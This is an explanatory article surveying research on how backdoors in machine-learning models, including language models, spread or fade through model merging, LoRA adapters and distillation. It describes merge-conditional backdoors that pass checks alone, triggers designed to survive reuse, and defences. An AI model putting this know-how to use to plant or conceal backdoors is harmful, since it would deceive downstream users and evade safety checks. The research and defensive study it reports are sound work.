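# How backdoors spread through model merging, distillation and adapters

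## How open models are reused, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a patch in an image, or a condition such as a certain topic. On other inputs the model works as expected, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data or by directly altering the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does.

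Backdoors can spread through open models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers share these models on model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 of them on 28 October 2026. Most developers start with a base model, which somebody else has pretrained on a large body of general data. They make a derivative by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower dataset), merging it with other models, compressing it, or attaching a small add-on module called an adapter. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has more than 160 merged derivatives, according to *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

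A backdoor in the original model may fade in the derivative, survive, or appear there for the first time. The outcome depends largely on how the derivative is made. Merging and adapters pass on weights, while distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, passes on only behaviour.

### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which that behaviour appears. Suppose the chosen behaviour is answering harmful requests, and a tester sends a chatbot 200 such requests with the trigger and the same 200 without it. The chatbot answers 180 with the trigger and 6 without it. Its attack success rate is 180/200, or 90%, and its false trigger rate is 6/200, or 3%.

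Neither rate alone shows whether a chatbot has a backdoor. A chatbot that answered 180 requests with the trigger and 170 without it would also have an attack success rate of 90%, but it would be unsafe either way, and the trigger would make little difference. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the false trigger rate from the attack success rate and calls the result the conditional gap. The gap is 87 percentage points for the backdoored chatbot and 5 for the one that is unsafe either way.

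Models without a backdoor can also have an attack success rate above zero, because the metric counts a success whenever a classifier makes an ordinary mistake and happens to choose the attacker's label. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, ran triggered inputs through text classifiers that had no backdoor. Averaged over five kinds of trigger, the attack success rate was 2.1% on a news dataset, 18.4% on a sentiment dataset and 42.4% on a dataset of possibly offensive language. A rate of 40% can therefore indicate a working backdoor on one task but result from ordinary mistakes on another.

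For models that write text, researchers also have to decide what counts as the chosen behaviour. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the answers to 300 harmful requests. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted responses that contained a brand name the attacker wanted to promote. It is best to compare each study's percentages with its own baseline before comparing them across studies.

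### Merging: adding up changes to the weights

Model merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The models must share an architecture and, in the standard case, a base model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the object that most methods now work with, the task vector. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $i$, the task vector is the difference between them:

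$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

The merged model is the base model plus the scaled task vectors of the $N$ contributors:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \tau_i$$

The factor $\lambda_i$ is the merging coefficient. With a single task vector and a coefficient of 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative coefficient can reduce a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. When they added pairs of image-classification task vectors, the merged models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialised models. The vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal, meaning they changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, which probably helps explain why they interfered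 so little.

Four methods recur in the research on backdoors:

- Simple averaging gives each of the $N$ models the coefficient $1/N$; *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging fine-tuned models often beats picking the best one.
- Task arithmetic gives every task vector the same fixed coefficient, commonly 0.3, however many models take part.
- TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, picks for every weight the direction (up or down) with the greater total movement, and averages only the changes that go that way.
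- DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets a random share $p$ of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, after which another method does the merging.

How much of a backdoor's weight change survives merging depends on the method. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually moves a weight by no more than 0.002. If a backdoored model moved a weight by 0.002 and four clean models left it unchanged, simple averaging over the five shrinks the change to 0.0004, and task arithmetic with a scaling factor of 0.3 shrinks it to 0.0006. TIES trims small changes, then averages only over the models that moved the weight in the chosen direction. If the backdoored model's change survives the trimming, it is the only one averaged, so the full 0.002 remains before the final scaling. DARE with $p = 0.9$ resets the change to zero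 with 90% probability and otherwise raises it to 0.02, so its expected value is still 0.002.

This arithmetic is only suggestive, because a backdoor depends on many weights acting together and a model's behaviour does not shrink in proportion to its task vector. It does agree with *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), which argues that conventional backdoors failed in its merged image classifiers because the coefficients, which the attacker does not choose, scaled the backdoored model's contribution down too far.

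### Adapters: a small file that changes a large model

Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small share of the weights, or small added ones, while the rest stay fixed. The most common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $h$. LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

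$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number that limits how complicated the change can be, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the change. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

The saving follows from the shapes. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts it in a formula, the adapter needs $r(d + k)$ parameters for a matrix that has $dk$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16:

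$$16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

The adapter is 128 times smaller than the matrix it modifies. The difference can be even greater across a whole model, because developers often adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Liu and colleagues report an adapter size of about 10 megabytes for Llama-2-7B, a 14-gigabyte model that runs on a single good graphics card.

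Users can load an adapter beside the base model, swap it for another, or run several at once. They can also fold it in permanently by adding $BA$ (with its scaling) to $W_0$, which leaves a full-size model with no separate adapter file to inspect. The scaled product $BA$ is the difference between the adapted matrix and the original, which makes it a task vector, so the merging formulas above apply to adapters with little change.

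The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users download adapters and use them immediately, without institutional review, and that hidden behaviour is hard to detect from the weights.

### Distillation: learning from another model's output

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student does not copy any of the teacher's weights, so it can acquire a backdoor only by learning it from the teacher's output. How much that output reveals about the teacher depends on the kind of distillation.

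A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Here, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_{<n}$ is the part of the response before position $n$, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign.

Sequence distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. If $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's response, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

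$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\log p_S(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) trains the student on a single likely response from the teacher, because the exact loss would sum over every response the teacher could give, which is far too many. In German–English translation, that single response carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The student is not shown the other responses the teacher might have given.

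Logit distillation supplies the missing part. Its name comes from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The student now tries to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at every position of a fixed text $y$:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $P$ differs from $Q$ and is zero when they are identical. Training on a teacher's probabilities, or "soft targets", goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which also smoothed them with a "temperature" setting to give unlikely options more weight.

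Both methods train the student on text that it did not write. In use, the student continues from its own words, and one early slip can lead it into territory where it has had no guidance. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, addressed this by letting the student write the response during training while the teacher scores it token by token. The loss keeps the same divergence and changes only the source of $y$:

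$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over responses the student generates. Some versions, including the one Fu and colleagues tested, swap $p_T$ and $p_S$ inside the divergence. According to Song and Zheng's *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the form above trains the student to assign probability to everything the teacher rates as likely, whereas the swapped form penalises it for favouring tokens the teacher rates as unlikely.

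Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text, which a user can collect through a paid service without having the weights. The other two methods need the teacher's probabilities, and on-policy distillation needs them for text the student generates during training. If no prompt contains the trigger, text from a teacher with a stealthy backdoor will look clean, but the teacher's probabilities may still differ from those of a clean model.

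### The attacker

Most studies of these routes assume that the attacker trains one model or adapter however they choose, publishes it, and then has no control over it. The user decides what to merge it with and which method and coefficients to use, or which student to distil from it and on what prompts.

Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one contributor to the merge is malicious, either a stranger on a model hub or one of several companies that pool their models. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the other models, the merging method or the checks that a hub may run before release. The published model or adapter has to be useful for people to download it. Liu and colleagues start from adapters that help with coding or mathematics and rely on that usefulness to distribute them. The attacker may want a model to mislabel images, give slanted opinions,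 insert hidden advertising or answer harmful requests.

Distillation studies assume that the attacker has somewhat more knowledge or influence. De Muri and colleagues assume that the attacker can guess which public datasets people will use for distillation, which seems fair because a few datasets dominate. Fu and colleagues assume that a very small share of the student's training prompts contains the trigger, perhaps because the user takes prompts from the teacher's publisher. This assumption is stronger, and their results depend on it, but the attacker still doesn't control the student's training settings or the answers it learns from.

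### Three views of what reuse does

Some researchers hold that reuse weakens backdoors. Their best evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who averaged a backdoored model with others, some of them also backdoored, and cut attack success by about 75% on average without knowing any trigger.

Others argue that backdoors survive reuse, and that the reassuring results come from attacks that weren't designed with reuse in mind. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, conventional backdoors succeeded on fewer than 20% of triggered inputs after merging, while backdoors designed for merging succeeded on more than 90%. De Muri and colleagues found a similar contrast in distillation. Six older backdoors had success rates below 6% in the student models, while one designed to transfer reached about 60%.

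The third view is that reuse can create a backdoor that no contributing model shows by itself. The strongest support comes from Chen and colleagues, who proved that, under mild conditions, a model's weights can lie inside the region where it refuses harmful requests, with or without the trigger, but so close to the edge that merging moves them out. They then trained such models, which passed existing backdoor checks on their own but answered harmful requests containing the trigger once merged with harmless models.

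## The view that merging weakens backdoors

A backdoor is usually in only one of the merged models, while the skills that people merge models for tend to be in several. Merging scales down each task vector before adding them together, so anything found in only one task vector shrinks, while anything found in most of them adds back up to roughly its original strength. On this view, merging a backdoored model with enough others will weaken or remove the backdoor, even if the developer doesn't know it is there.

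Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested a general form of this argument in *Fuse to Forget*. They fine-tuned six copies of BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They also taught each copy a different shortcut, in which artificial tokens in the review gave away the label, much as a trigger would. Each copy learned its shortcut with more than 95% accuracy. Averaging the six copies reduced accuracy on the shortcut examples to around chance, but the averaged model classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate copies did. In another test, two copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own. Averaging them slightly weakened the shared shortcut and mostly removed the others.

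### The arithmetic of dilution

Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, analyse a network simple enough to work through by hand. It has two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and it turns an input $x$ into $W_2 W_1 x$. Fine-tuning changes the layers by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$. If a merge adds only a fraction $\lambda$ of those changes, the weights multiply out to

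$$(W_2 + \lambda \Delta W_2)(W_1 + \lambda \Delta W_1) = W_2 W_1 + \lambda (W_2 \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2 W_1) + \lambda^2 \Delta W_2 \Delta W_1$$

The first term is what the base model already does. The second is what fine-tuning added, including any backdoor, and it shrinks in proportion to the merging coefficient. The third is usually so small that Li and colleagues leave it out.

An invented example shows how this can disable a backdoor. Suppose a classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. On a film review that contains the trigger, the attacker's label needs 4 extra points to win, and the backdoor adds 6, so the attack succeeds in the original model. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 cuts the backdoor's contribution to $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$ points, and averaging the model with nine clean models cuts it to $6/10 = 0.6$. Both fall short of 4, so the attack fails. Averaging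 doesn't weaken the ordinary skill if all ten models add the same 3 points to the correct label, because their average also adds 3.

Real inputs differ in how many points the attacker's label needs. In an average of two models, the backdoor in this example would add 3 points, enough for a review that needs 2 but not for one that needs 4. The attack should therefore still work on some inputs after a merge with few partners, and the experiments below support this.

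The example also suggests that merging in more models weakens the backdoor only under averaging. With a fixed coefficient of 0.3, the backdoor contributes 1.8 points whether the merge includes one other model or nine. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on their merge-conditional backdoor, which makes a language model answer harmful requests containing the trigger only after the model has been merged.

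| Models merged | Attack success, averaging | Attack success, fixed coefficient | False trigger rate, fixed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 95.0% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Under averaging, even this purpose-built backdoor largely stopped working once the backdoored model was merged with three or more others, and the false trigger rate stayed at zero throughout. With a fixed coefficient, adding more models barely changed attack success. But the seven-model merge answered nearly all harmful requests with or without the trigger, so it had lost its safety training in general and the backdoor hardly mattered.

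### What the linear picture leaves out

Real networks have non-linear steps between their layers, so the linear picture is an approximation, though it seems fairly good for models fine-tuned from a large pretrained one. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) rely on this approximation and attribute its accuracy to the model's size and the amount of pretraining, but they tested only image classifiers. They also found that attack success rises sharply rather than steadily as the backdoor's coefficient grows. A threshold like the 4-point one in the example would produce that pattern.

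The boundary between two classes can also be curved. Zhang and colleagues describe a triggered image that is classified as the attacker's class at coefficients of 0 and 1 but not at 0.3. This could not happen if the scores changed linearly between 0 and 1.

The example also assumes that the partners do not react to the trigger. This is probably nearly true when they were trained on unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between the task vectors of different tasks, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Partners trained on the same task as the backdoored model may counteract the backdoor as well as dilute it, because they push a triggered input towards its correct label.

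### The first full test

In 2024 Arora and colleagues were the first to propose merging as a way to clean backdoored models. Their defence was a simple average of model weights, which did not need the original training data. They tested it mainly on BERT classifiers for four tasks: judging film reviews, spotting offensive language, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. For each task they prepared five backdoored models, each with a different kind of trigger: rare words, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, swapped synonyms, or ordinary words that the attacker had tied to one label. In the main tests, they poisoned 20% of the training examples.

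On film reviews, the backdoors succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs before merging. Averaging each backdoored model with a single clean one lowered the success rates to between 35% and 66%. Averaging the five backdoored models with one another, without the clean model, lowered them further, to between 4% and 49%. Each model had learned a different trigger, so the other four behaved much like clean models when that trigger appeared. Adding the clean model to the five lowered the rates slightly more.

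The table gives the results of the six-model merge, averaged over the five backdoors. The clean model's rate is roughly the lowest a defence could realistically achieve.

| Task | Attack success before | After merging | Clean model | Accuracy before | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Offensive language | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
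| News topics | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Question answering | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 89.5% | 88.9% |

Merging lowered the attack success rate to within about 1 to 11 percentage points of the clean model's rate. Accuracy rose slightly on three tasks and fell by 0.6 points on the fourth.

A developer will not always find clean models trained on the same data, so Arora and colleagues merged backdoored film-review models with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. For the rare-word backdoor, merging with one clean model left attack success at 78% to 99.5%, depending on the model. Merging with two left it at 22% to 54%, and merging with three left it at 13%. They also tried 28 pairs of sentiment models from Hugging Face, whose training they knew little about, and again saw large reductions.

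Merging also weakened backdoors in larger models. In film-review classifiers built on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, it cut the rare-word backdoor's success rate to 7% and 5%. Arora and colleagues also took text-generating models from a public competition on detecting backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write a malicious string. Averaging with one clean model reduced attack success from 98.5% to 2%. Here, however, the merged model performed worse than the clean one. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the merged model scored 55.5%, compared with 61.8% for the clean model and 50.0% for the backdoored one.

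Unequal training also weakened the defence. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and its single clean partner for only three, the merged model still had an attack success rate of 67.3%. In the linear picture, longer training could change the weights more, so that the backdoor adds more than 6 points to begin with. Merging all six models largely removed the problem, even with training lengths mixed at random.

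In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found support for this view when they tested language models that grade other models' answers. In their most severe attack, a backdoored judge raised the attacker's score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Merging two backdoored judges, one trained to score answers and the other to pick the better of two, reduced attack success to nearly zero.

### What the view has to assume

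Merging weakens backdoors reliably only when enough models are merged, and Arora and colleagues had no theory of how many that is. Li and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, tested a larger classifier, RoBERTa-large, and found that averaging two models often leaves a working backdoor. On news topics, after a merge with one clean model, the rare-word backdoor still had a success rate of 65% and the inserted-sentence backdoor 57%. The earlier six-model merge had reduced both to about 1% in the smaller BERT. Adding a third model lowered success rates substantially. On film reviews, pairs of backdoored models had average success rates of 21% to 62%, and groups of three had 9% to 21%.

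The merging method matters more when fewer models are merged. In the six-model merges of Arora and colleagues, TIES did about as well as averaging. In the two-model news merges of Li and colleagues, TIES left the same two backdoors with attack success rates of 87% and 93%. This fits how TIES works, since a clean model that barely changed a weight does not dilute the backdoored model's change to it. Fisher merging, which gives more influence to the weights that matter most to each model, can also preserve a backdoor. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) reports 94.6% attack success after one Fisher merge of image classifiers.

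The backdoors also have to be independent of one another. If two models out of four have the same backdoor, averaging gives it a weight of 2/4, the same as if one model out of two had it. Li and colleagues merged four film-review models, two pairs that each shared a backdoor. The two backdoors succeeded on 56.3% and 7.4% of triggered inputs, the same rates as in the merge of just two models. Models could share a backdoor because an attacker published it under several names, or by accident because several developers trained on the same poisoned dataset. If the backdoor were in the common base model, the task vectors would not contain it, so no merging coefficient would scale it down.

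The last assumption is that the attacker did not plan for merging. Arora and colleagues tested backdoors that other researchers had designed for a single model, and Zhang and colleagues agree that such backdoors mostly fail in merged models. Pawlak and colleagues compared a conventional backdoor with one designed for merging, testing each by averaging one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones. The conventional backdoor succeeded on 0.2% to 0.3% of triggered images, while the one designed for merging succeeded on 27% in one dataset and 84% in another.

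Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to the trigger, which exploits a weakness that the base model already has. Part of the trigger's effect therefore doesn't come from the attacker's task vector, and averaging cannot dilute that part. In the invented example, if the base model's own weakness supplied 3.5 of the 4 points, the 0.6 points left after averaging ten models would be enough for the attack to succeed. This limit of plain averaging is one reason researchers now work on defences designed for merging. The defence in *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), for example, cut average attack success from 80% to 7% in a six-task merge with two backdoored models.

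## The view that distillation filters backdoors out

Unlike merging, distillation copies no weights, so the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the teacher never shows the hidden behaviour and the student has no examples of it to imitate. On this view, distilling a suspect model on clean data produces a student with the teacher's skills but not its backdoor.

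The argument is exact for logit distillation, because the loss depends on the teacher only through its probabilities on the training inputs. If a backdoored teacher and a clean one give the same probabilities on all of those inputs, the loss is the same for both, so the same training run produces the same student even if the teachers respond differently to the trigger. This assumes that no training input contains the trigger, that the student starts without a backdoor, and that planting the backdoor left the teacher's other outputs unchanged, which is at best approximately true.

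Image classifiers fit the argument fairly well. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested ten teachers, each with a different backdoor that succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered images. They distilled each teacher into a smaller classifier on 10,000 clean images of the kind the teacher had trained on. Attack success in the students ranged from 0% to 17.8% and averaged 5.5%. De Muri and colleagues use the same argument to explain the low success rates of older backdoors in language models, saying that the clean dataset gave the student no signal about the backdoor.

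### How distillation became a defence

*Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (Yoshida and Fujino, 2020) proposed distillation as a remedy for image classifiers trained on tampered data. Many later defences address a harder case, in which the user wants to remove the backdoor but keep the model, so the student is the backdoored model itself or a copy of it. Clean inputs alone may not help much, because the student already handles them correctly.

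Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, assumed that the user has clean images amounting to 5% of the training data. Their defence works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. Take the original backdoored model as the student.
3. Run both models on the clean images and compute attention maps at three depths. An attention map shows how strongly each region of an image activates the network.
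4. Train the student briefly to classify the images correctly and to bring its attention maps close to the teacher's.

A layer of an image classifier consists of many channels, each of which responds to some feature across the image. If $F_c$ is the response of channel $c$, the attention map is $A(F) = \sum_c |F_c|^2$. The student's loss adds the differences between the two models' maps to the usual classification loss:

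$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here $l$ runs over the three depths, $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, and $\beta$ sets how much the maps count.

Averaged over six backdoors, attack success fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone, which produces the teacher, left attack success at 37.4%, so the student ended up less vulnerable to the backdoors than its teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues suggest this happens because the map adds up all the channels, so training can adjust those that serve the backdoor even when clean images do not activate them.

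The defence's success depended heavily on the choice of teacher. When the backdoored model taught the fine-tuned copy, attack success fell only slightly. The amount of clean data also affected the result. With 1% of the training data instead of 5%, average attack success was 35.9% after the defence.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) needs neither a fine-tuned teacher nor labels. The teacher is the suspect model itself, backdoor included. The student is a copy with some weights replaced by random values, about 1% in the early layers and up to 27% in the deeper ones. This damages the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, but also some of the model's ordinary accuracy. The student then regains accuracy by learning to match the teacher's probabilities on 2,500 clean images. Those images contain no trigger, so they give the student no examples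 from which to relearn the link.

On a dataset of everyday objects and animals, average attack success fell from 97.2% to 3.7%, and accuracy from 92.7% to 91.6%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 97.5% to 0.5%, and accuracy from 97.9% to 97.1%. In the same tests, Neural Attention Distillation left attack success at 11.3% and 31.8% respectively, even though it had labelled images. This is good evidence for the filtering view, since the teacher had a working backdoor throughout.

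The cleansing was less reliable when the images came from a different source. With one collection of unrelated photographs, the average attack success rate on the first dataset was 15.3%, but a backdoor triggered by faint random noise succeeded 61.8% of the time. Pang and colleagues suspect that some photographs contain similar noise.

### Cleaning a large language model with a small one

In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a small model to teach a much larger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The teacher is BERT, which they fine-tune on clean, labelled examples of the user's task. The student is the backdoored model, and training changes only a small set of added weights, such as a LoRA adapter. The student learns to give the correct label and to match the teacher's output probabilities and last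 hidden state, the internal vector from which a model computes its answer. An extra layer converts the teacher's vector to the size of the student's.

In one test, Llama 3 judged film reviews and had a backdoor triggered by a rare word. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean reviews, the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. With the small teacher, it succeeded 2.2% of the time, and accuracy was almost unchanged, at 95.8% compared with 96.1%. In a model that wrote summaries, attack success was 0.2% with the defence and 95.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. The defence did much worse on news topics with a trigger based on sentence structure, where attack success in Vicuna fell only from 95.2% to 46.8%.

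Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the loss separately, using film reviews and an inserted-sentence trigger.

| Training signal | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 99.9% | 83.1% |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 84.3% | 68.5% |
| Labels and teacher's hidden state | 5.4% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% |

Matching the teacher's probabilities did little by itself to remove the backdoor. We would expect this from the filtering argument when the student already has the backdoor. The student's answers to clean reviews are mostly right, so training it to imitate a clean teacher's answers changes it little. Distillation on clean inputs seems better at keeping a backdoor out of a new student than at removing one from a student that already has it.

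Matching internal states can also help the attacker if the teacher has the backdoor. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, uploaded a backdoored image classifier to Hugging Face, downloaded it from another account and distilled it by matching its internal features. The student inherited the backdoor, a type designed to survive further training.

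A user who has recovered the trigger can try to train the backdoor out more directly. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The teacher is a frozen copy of the poisoned model and receives each prompt without the trigger. The student receives the same prompt with the trigger inserted and learns to match the teacher's clean prediction.

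### Text compared with probabilities

None of these defences shows what happens in ordinary language-model distillation, where the developer only wants a useful student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Qwen and Gemma model families. In each family, one teacher was used to train two students, one of the same size as the teacher and one smaller.

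The study compared four channels, combining two kinds of training data with two kinds of distillation. The data were either 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, or 3,000 prompts that asked the teacher to continue a list of numbers. The student learned either from the teacher's text (sequence distillation) or from its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position (logit distillation).

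Some teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues tried four triggers: a made-up word, two numbers, and a combination of frequent words modelled on the triggers that De Muri and colleagues designed to transfer. These teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers also tested whether students would inherit higher scores from other teachers that had trained on one of two science benchmarks, GPQA or ARC-Challenge. No student saw a benchmark question or a demonstration of the backdoor.

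The table gives averages over the four students and, for refusals, over the four triggers.

| Student | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.3% | 72.7% | 2.2% |
| Text, number lists | 29.4% | 75.1% | 2.1% |
| Text, ordinary questions | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.3% |
| Probabilities, number lists | 28.2% | 74.7% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities, ordinary questions | 31.1% | 75.2% | 31.0% |

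Benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels on average, but the backdoor did not pass through text. Students that learned from text refused about as rarely as they had before distillation, while those that learned from probabilities on the same ordinary questions refused far more often. The highest rate was 85.5%, in the larger Gemma student with the frequent-word trigger, compared with 1.5% when the same student learned from text.

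That maximum overstates the risk from a conventional backdoor, because ordinary questions can contain the frequent words that make up the trigger. With the made-up word and the numbers, logit distillation on ordinary questions produced refusal rates of 6.5% to 46%. The average was 22%, still well above the rates before distillation, so clean prompts did not fully protect students that learned from probabilities.

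The evidence for the benchmark results is weaker than for the backdoor results. Most settings had a single training run, and the GPQA test has only 198 questions, so the largest average gain amounts to nine or ten more correct answers. When the smaller Qwen student learned from number lists, a teacher that had never trained on GPQA produced more than half the gain. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is stronger for this student. After learning from text on ordinary questions, it scored 57.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher and 49.2% with the teacher that had not trained on the benchmark.

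### Why a broad property leaves traces

Training on a benchmark probably slightly changes a teacher's output probabilities on many kinds of prompt. These changes affect which words or numbers the teacher writes, and a student that trains on thousands of responses can pick up the overall pattern. The designer of a backdoor, by contrast, trains the teacher to respond normally when the trigger is absent, which keeps most of the evidence of the backdoor out of the teacher's text.

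An invented example shows how probabilities can still reveal it. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 training prompts slightly resemble the trigger, and on each of these the teacher's chance of starting a refusal rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. If the teacher writes one response to each prompt, the expected number of refusals among those 300 is

$$300 \times 0.002 = 0.6$$

There is a 55% chance that the text contains no backdoored answers. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities receives the raised probability of such an answer on all 300 prompts, including those the teacher answered normally. The example doesn't explain why the student models tested by Mansurov and colleagues responded to made-up words and numbers that didn't appear in the ordinary questions.

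### Which form of the view the evidence supports

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students from three model families partly on the teacher's text and partly on its probabilities. When no training prompt contained the trigger, the students gave the teacher's refusal on at most 2.4% of triggered inputs. This result seems at first to support a stronger version of the view, in which clean prompts protect students even under logit distillation.

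However, Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the teacher's exact wording. Mansurov and colleagues found that an exact-wording test gave 0% for every student, including one that refused 85.5% of the time according to a language-model judge. The students had learned to refuse in different words, and some described the trigger as a typing error. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled responses, so its count is probably the better measure. The low rates reported by Sumit and colleagues therefore don't rule out a leak through probabilities.

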